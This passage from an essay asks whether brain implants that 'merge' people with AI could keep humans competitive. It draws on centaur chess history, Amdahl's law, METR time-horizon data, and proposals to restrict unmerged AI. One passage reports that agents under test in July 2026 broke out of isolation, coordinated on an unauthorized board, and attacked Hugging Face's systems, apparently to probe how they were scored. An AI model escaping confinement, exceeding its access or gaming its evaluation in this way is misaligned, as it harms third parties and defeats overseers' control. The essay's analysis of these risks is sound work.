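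Less dramatic misuse is easier to foresee. Dhawan (2026), in *China’s First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance*, points out that neither the Chinese nor the American approval process is meant to settle who controls a patient's neural data afterwards, how long anyone may keep it, or whether a company may train AI on it. A single signature before surgery typically covers treatment, research and commercial use. Dhawan proposes that patients consent to each of these separately and be able to change their minds later. Axios' *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry* (2026) notes, however, that giving patients more control of their data might leave developers with less of it for improving the programs that decode brain signals.

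These are ordinary privacy problems for now, but they would become political if a state could demand the recordings. Platt mentions that the European Commission's research service has identified areas where neurotechnology may need new policies, including defense and law enforcement.

### Whether anyone could get far ahead

All these fears assume that one group could have a powerful implant while others went without it for long enough to matter. Slow medical regulation is one reason to doubt this. A company must test an implant on patients for years, with doctors and officials watching, so other people would probably have advance warning of a dangerous device. An enhancement that worked would also appear first in a trial, where the participants might be people with ALS rather than people close to the company's founder.

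This protection is real, but it varies between countries. According to Dhawan, China approved innovative devices in an average of 180 days in 2024, while the equivalent American process takes just over 300 days at best. China also gave NEO a billing code within 48 hours of approving it, so that hospitals could charge for it. In the United States, Medicare does not yet cover implantable brain-computer interfaces, according to NSCEB. Faster approval is good for patients, and nothing suggests that China has approved anything unsafe. But countries that compete on speed will be tempted to shorten the period in which outsiders can notice a problem. Medical device regulators also assess whether an implant is safe for the patient without assessing whether the patient will be a danger to other people.

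Musk and Urban would probably reply that implants could become cheap and widely available. Mobile phones were once for rich people, and now billions of people have one. Musk said in 2020 that he wanted the price of an implant, including surgery, to fall to a few thousand dollars.

However, surgery spreads more slowly than phones do. NSCEB says that only select hospitals can perform the operations that most current implants require. If 1,000 hospitals each did 10 implants a day, 250 days a year, they would treat 2.5 million people a year and need about 11 years to reach a tenth of American adults. That is a long time if early users can think far better than everyone else. A device that needed no surgery could spread much faster, which is a good reason to prefer DARPA's approach if anyone can make it work.

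To spread power widely, cheap implants would also have to give users control of the software. If a billion people had implants and one company could update them all, power would be more concentrated than it is today, even if each user felt more capable. Phone owners live with automatic updates because they can put the phone down. Musk's hope of spreading AI among everyone would require that people can refuse an update, switch suppliers or run the software themselves, which medical implants don't normally allow.

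The remaining reply is that AI companies may soon have much of this power without brain implants. A chief executive who can direct millions of copies of a very capable AI system gains little from a faster connection to it. Slow typing might still limit him, but he could tell one copy to manage the rest. If that is right, people who worry about a merged elite are worrying about the wrong technology, and rules about who may command the most capable AI matter more than rules about implants. This is a good reply to the fear that merging would create a new ruling class, but it does not support the claim that merging would protect people from AI, because the most powerful person in this scenario has no implant.

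## AI systems joined to no one

AI systems don't need to be joined to people either. Suppose Ruth's merger works perfectly, so that her planner shares her goals, she understands everything it does, and her new abilities have not corrupted her. An AI system in another building could still break into her hospital's computers, and her implant wouldn't change that system's goals.

Even a perfect merger therefore protects people only if dangerous unmerged AI doesn't exist, if it is weaker than merged people, or if somebody restrains it. Musk recognized part of this in 2017, when he said that digital superintelligence should not get too far ahead of the brain interface. People who merged only with goal-free tools would depend on the same conditions.

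Much of the hope for merging with AI depends on the idea that a person and a machine together will beat a machine alone. Chess players have tested this longer than anyone else.

### Teams of people and chess programs

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. He also tried having people and computers play as partners, aiming for "a synthesis of the best of man and machine", as he recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010). In his first such match, both players had a computer, and they drew 3–3. The blog Teeming Multitudes (2010) quotes his explanation that the machine had canceled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

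In 2005 a chess website held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs using three computers won. In a passage reproduced in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, Kasparov attributes their win to their skill at getting the computers to look deeply into the right positions. He concludes that weak players with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong computer alone, and even strong players who worked less well with their machines.

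That story has become the standard example of why people should work with AI, but it describes one tournament. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances by entrants in eight freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008 with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. He used a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. The freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same moves as Stockfish, but they did slightly worse than the computers on average error size. Many of the best computer performances came from matches with more thinking time, which may partly explain the difference.

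By 2014 the teams, which players call centaurs, had only a small lead over programs playing alone. Nickel's *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reported on a tournament he was directing, in which 30 invited players could enter moves themselves or let a program play. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had beaten programs 24 times, lost 13 times and drawn 59 games. The score was 53.5 to 42.5, which is too close to rule out luck. The centaurs scored about 65% with white and 45% with black, so Nickel thought their advantage came mainly from better opening choices. A centaur, Anson Williams, won the tournament with a team of helpers, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

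Nickel also described how people got in the way. They lost time operating the programs and sometimes entered the wrong move. One player missed a winning attack because he believed several of his programs, which rated it as no better than a draw. His opponent, who was running a different program, saw the danger while waiting.

Three years later, the lead had almost disappeared. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, an entrant who posts as Ozymandias estimated how well everyone had played over 20 rounds of another large tournament. The best program was rated 11 points above the best centaur with a comparable number of games, which under the usual rating formula means it would score about 52% against that centaur. Ozymandias also corrected results decided by obvious accidents such as mouse slips. This makes sense for measuring chess skill, but it favors the centaurs, because a program playing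 alone doesn't make mouse slips.

### What people still add

Some players in the 2017 tournament still thought they played better as centaurs. One explained in the forum discussion *$20,000 ICUC* that he used his own opening research and, when programs disagreed at a critical point, picked an aggressive move that fitted his hunch about where an attack might succeed. Ozymandias agreed that a centaur was better than a program, but thought the difference was so small that entering as a centaur had become a matter of style.

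Correspondence chess gives people their best chance, because players have days for each move and the international federation lets them use programs. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship this way. In American Chess Magazine's *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he describes his contribution as finding an effective way to join human reasoning to computing power. For example, he steered games toward fixed pawn structures, where a long plan matters even if the program rates the position as exactly equal.

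Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, gives examples from his own games. In a game he began in 2017, he surprised the Russian champion with a move that he had thought of himself and then confirmed by computer. Against Sergey Osipov in the world final, he followed a plan that he believed extended further ahead than the programs could calculate, maneuvering for dozens of moves until Osipov advanced a single pawn. He thinks long maneuvers of this kind may be the main hope left for human players. But the game against Osipov ended in a draw, and one of Edwards's wins in the final came from a clerical error.

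The results since then are bleaker. According to Slashdot, 119 of the 136 games in Edwards's final were draws. The next final, which ended in August 2025, had 126 draws, and all 10 wins came because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died suddenly. Tani (2025) records in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that the 10 players who received those wins shared the title.

This doesn't prove that the people contributed nothing. Every entrant was a person with programs, so the draws show that the teams were evenly matched, not how a program alone would have done. Chess also seems to have a ceiling, because most strong players suspect that perfect play leads to a draw. If it does, nobody can show an advantage once both sides play almost perfectly. Running a hospital or designing a drug has no such ceiling, so people's contributions might stay visible for longer, or the AI's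 lead might keep growing.

Programs have also taken over the job that people did best, choosing between programs that disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now makes that choice. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes a simulation of a similar arrangement, which paired Leela, a chess program that had learned by playing itself, with Maia, a program that imitates human players. The researchers found that the pair could, in principle, do much better than either program alone, and that a network they trained to recognize which partner had the advantage did this better than a chess expert. Human ways of thinking may stay useful even when there are no longer any humans on the team.

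The meta-analysis of human-AI teams also found that pairs did worse than the AI alone where the AI was the stronger partner. In chess, the human's contribution became hard to detect about 20 years after Kasparov's defeat. Other fields may take more or less time. Chess also has a goal everyone agrees on, whereas a hospital needs somebody to say what it is for, and Ruth can do that. But a competitor who doesn't care what the hospital is for gains nothing from having her there.

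### The cost of keeping a person involved

A person can also make a pair slower. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the remaining parts come to take most of the time. For a person and an AI that work in turn, his rule is

overall speedup = 1 / (h/k + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the work that needs the person, k is how many times faster a link makes that person, and s is how many times faster the AI does the rest.

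Suppose planning a new surgical wing takes 100 hours of human work, and 10 of those hours have to be Ruth's. If the planner does the other 90 hours 100 times faster, it finishes in 54 minutes. The whole job then takes 10.9 hours, about 9 times faster than before. An AI that did everything itself would need one hour.

The table gives the overall speedup when 10% of the work needs Ruth.

| Speed of the AI | Ruth at normal speed | Ruth made 10 times faster | AI alone |
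|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 times | 9 | 53 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 92 | 1,000 |

A link that made Ruth ten times faster would help a lot, and it would close the gap with an AI of moderate speed. But it would have to speed up her thinking as well as her typing. If she spends nine of her ten hours thinking and one entering instructions, a link that let her enter them instantly would save her only an hour.

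She could also cut her share of the work to one hour, so that the job took about two hours instead of 10.9. She would have a tenth of the time to examine the plan, but a manager in a hurry might well accept that. People could lose most of their influence over AI systems this way, even if no system tried to take it.

The calculation exaggerates how much Ruth slows the job when something else is also slow. Suppose 20 of the 100 hours are spent waiting for building inspections that neither she nor the planner can speed up. The job then takes 30.7 hours with her and 20.8 without her, so removing her saves only about a third of the time. She would also be worth waiting for if she caught one mistake that would have delayed the job by a week. A person is a much greater handicap in work done entirely on computers, such as cyberattacks.

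niplav describes the same reversal. While an AI is worse than people at a task, the AI limits what a merged pair can do. Once it is better at most of what the task needs, the human becomes the limit, and the pair may lose to systems with no human part.

### Bostrom's doubts about brain interfaces

A defender of merging has to hope that brain interfaces can raise that limit a long way. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought such interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence because the surgery is risky, the senses are hard to compete with, and other parts of the brain would probably hold people back anyway.

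He pointed out that the eye can send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and that a large part of the brain is devoted to making sense of them. Sending more data would do little to speed up thought unless the rest of the brain improved as well. An implant that improved nearly all of the brain would amount to a human-level AI, and such a computer would work just as well outside the skull.

niplav notes that Bostrom was asking whether interfaces could create superintelligence, not whether they could align it. Here, though, his question is the relevant one, since merged people would have to hold their own against unmerged AI. Musk could reply that the eye's 10 million bits all travel inward, whereas he complains about how slowly people get information out. That is a fair answer to part of Bostrom's case. It doesn't help if people are slow to decide what they want to say, as the estimate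 of 10 bits a second for human choices suggests.

One of niplav's readers proposed connecting people to one another instead. Human brains wired together might become superintelligent as a group, and the group would start with human values. It would need only narrow AI systems, to translate between the brains. Bostrom had doubts about this too, because each brain stores concepts differently and there is no standard format for transferring them. The reader expected AI to learn the translation. If it could, the group would know far more than any one member, but it would still run on neurons.

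A participant in the Bostrom reading group argued that people can get the same benefit without surgery. He wrote that an organization of people with steadily better AI tools has no upper limit to its intelligence and might be the way to keep AI under control. Someone replied that most of the intelligence would then come from the AI. He accepted that, but thought an AI alone would have large gaps that people could fill. His argument depends on those gaps lasting.

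### What AI does without people in 2026

AI systems still lack some abilities, but they can work alone for much longer than they could a few years ago. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put this at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, it had reached at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

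These figures are based on a 50% success rate, which would be unacceptable in most hospitals. The test tasks are also tidier than real jobs, with a clear finish and a way to check the result. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so its chart can no longer show the strongest models' progress.

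In September 2026, Anthropic published a different measure, the share of its own AI research that Claude "leads". It put the share at 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders should treat the number cautiously. In an independent test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

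AI systems can carry out an attack without anyone directing them, as some did in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large number of AI agents, and some of them broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scoring them.

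The attack ran from July 11 to July 13, and OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. People had started the test and could still contain the agents afterwards, so the agents remained partly under human control. But no person chose the target, and giving someone at either company a brain implant would not have changed the agents' aims. Preventing the attack would have required aligning the agents, confining them properly or spotting them sooner.

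### How long an implant's advantage would last

niplav's main reason for doubting brain interfaces is that they seem to improve people by a constant factor, while AI keeps improving. METR's January figures imply that time horizons had been doubling about every three months since 2024, compared with about seven months over the longer period from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic come to about four months.

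If AI capability doubles every four months, a tenfold improvement in human ability would offset about 13 months of AI progress, or a little over three doublings. This table shows how many months other improvements would offset.

| AI doubles every | Twofold gain | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 months | 4 | 13 | 27 |
| 7 months | 7 | 23 | 47 |

Even a hundredfold gain, far beyond anything that an implant has done for a healthy person, would last only about two to four years.

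This is only a rough illustration, since a system that can finish tasks twice as long is not simply twice as capable, and nobody has a common scale for people and AI. AI progress might also slow down, and a constant advantage would then last much longer. Implants would improve too, and their makers can update the software without operating again, but the brain would stay much as it is. For the pair to keep up indefinitely, the AI part would have to supply a growing share of the pair's ability, and the pair's safety would depend more and more on that part's goals.

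A defender could answer that 13 months might be enough. People who were ten times more capable for a year could perhaps do enough alignment research that they no longer needed the advantage.

### Merged people as researchers and defenders

That plan would work only if the link helped alignment research more than it helped everybody else. niplav expects researchers who make AI more capable to get the same implants. Suppose the world is six years from dangerous AI and ten years from knowing how to align it. If implants double the speed of both kinds of research, those times become three years and five. The gap shrinks from four years to two, but dangerous AI still comes first.

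The order could change if only safety researchers had the implants. niplav thinks a company in Neuralink's position could make a decisive difference if it gained a strong lead and supplied only organizations working on alignment. Nothing suggests the current companies plan to do this. Neuralink has connected its implant to an agent from Musk's AI company, and OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, so the most likely early partners are companies that build advanced AI.

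niplav mentions a less direct route. Better interfaces would teach neuroscientists more about the living brain, which might help them to emulate one on a computer. An emulated researcher could think faster than any person with an implant and would still have largely human values. This would get around the slowness of neurons, but by replacing the biological person, and nobody can yet emulate a human brain.

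Merged people might instead defend everyone else. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for a similar path in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that favor defense over attack. He also thinks closer links between people and computers, starting with brain interfaces, are the most natural way for humans to keep real influence in a world with superintelligence. He argues that if people give feedback at every step of a decision, they have less reason to hand the high-level planning to an AI that might pursue other goals.

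Merging suits some kinds of defense well. A merged engineer could find and repair weaknesses in a hospital's software months before anyone attacked, when a few seconds' delay would not matter. But feedback at every step slows the pair down in Amdahl's formula, and that delay would matter a great deal during an attack by hundreds of agents. The engineer could set general rules beforehand and let AI systems respond by themselves, but those systems would then be acting without her and would need to have been aligned by some other means.

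Defense also has to be practical with the resources defenders have. An attacker may need only one weakness in one hospital, while defenders have to protect every hospital. Merged defenders could still succeed if repairs are easy to copy, since one engineer's fix can protect every hospital that uses the same program.

### Restricting unmerged AI

Governments could try to remove the competition by limiting what AI systems may do on their own. A similar limit already works in chess. Organizers of ordinary tournaments forbid players to consult a computer, and people still compete for world titles even though a phone could beat them. The rule holds because organizers can watch the players and because nobody needs the best possible moves outside the game.

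Hospitals, banks and armies need the best decisions they can get. A law that allowed powerful AI only when joined to a person would force them to give up speed, perhaps a great deal of it, and would give an advantage to anyone who cheated. A company could comply on paper by hiring someone with an implant to approve everything. Inspectors would have to check that the person really controlled the pair, which is hard even for that person to establish. Other countries would have to accept similar limits, or the most capable unmerged systems would run there.

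Such a law may still be possible. The most powerful AI systems run in large data centers that governments can find and inspect, and the events of July 2026 gave companies and officials a reason to want limits. But a government that could reliably restrict unmerged AI could also restrict dangerous AI without anyone having an implant. Merging would then play a smaller role, letting people enjoy some of the benefits of advanced AI while the restrictions lasted. Buterin suggests that people may find this path easier to accept than a bare demand to pause AI.

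All of these replies work only if merging arrives in time. By the previous section's estimate, American regulators could approve Neuralink's present implant at the end of 2030 at the earliest, and only for patients with ALS. If the four-month doubling trend held for the four years until then, which is far from certain, the tasks that AI systems could complete alone would become about 4,000 times longer. Any law against unmerged AI would therefore have to work for years before there were any merged people to help protect others.
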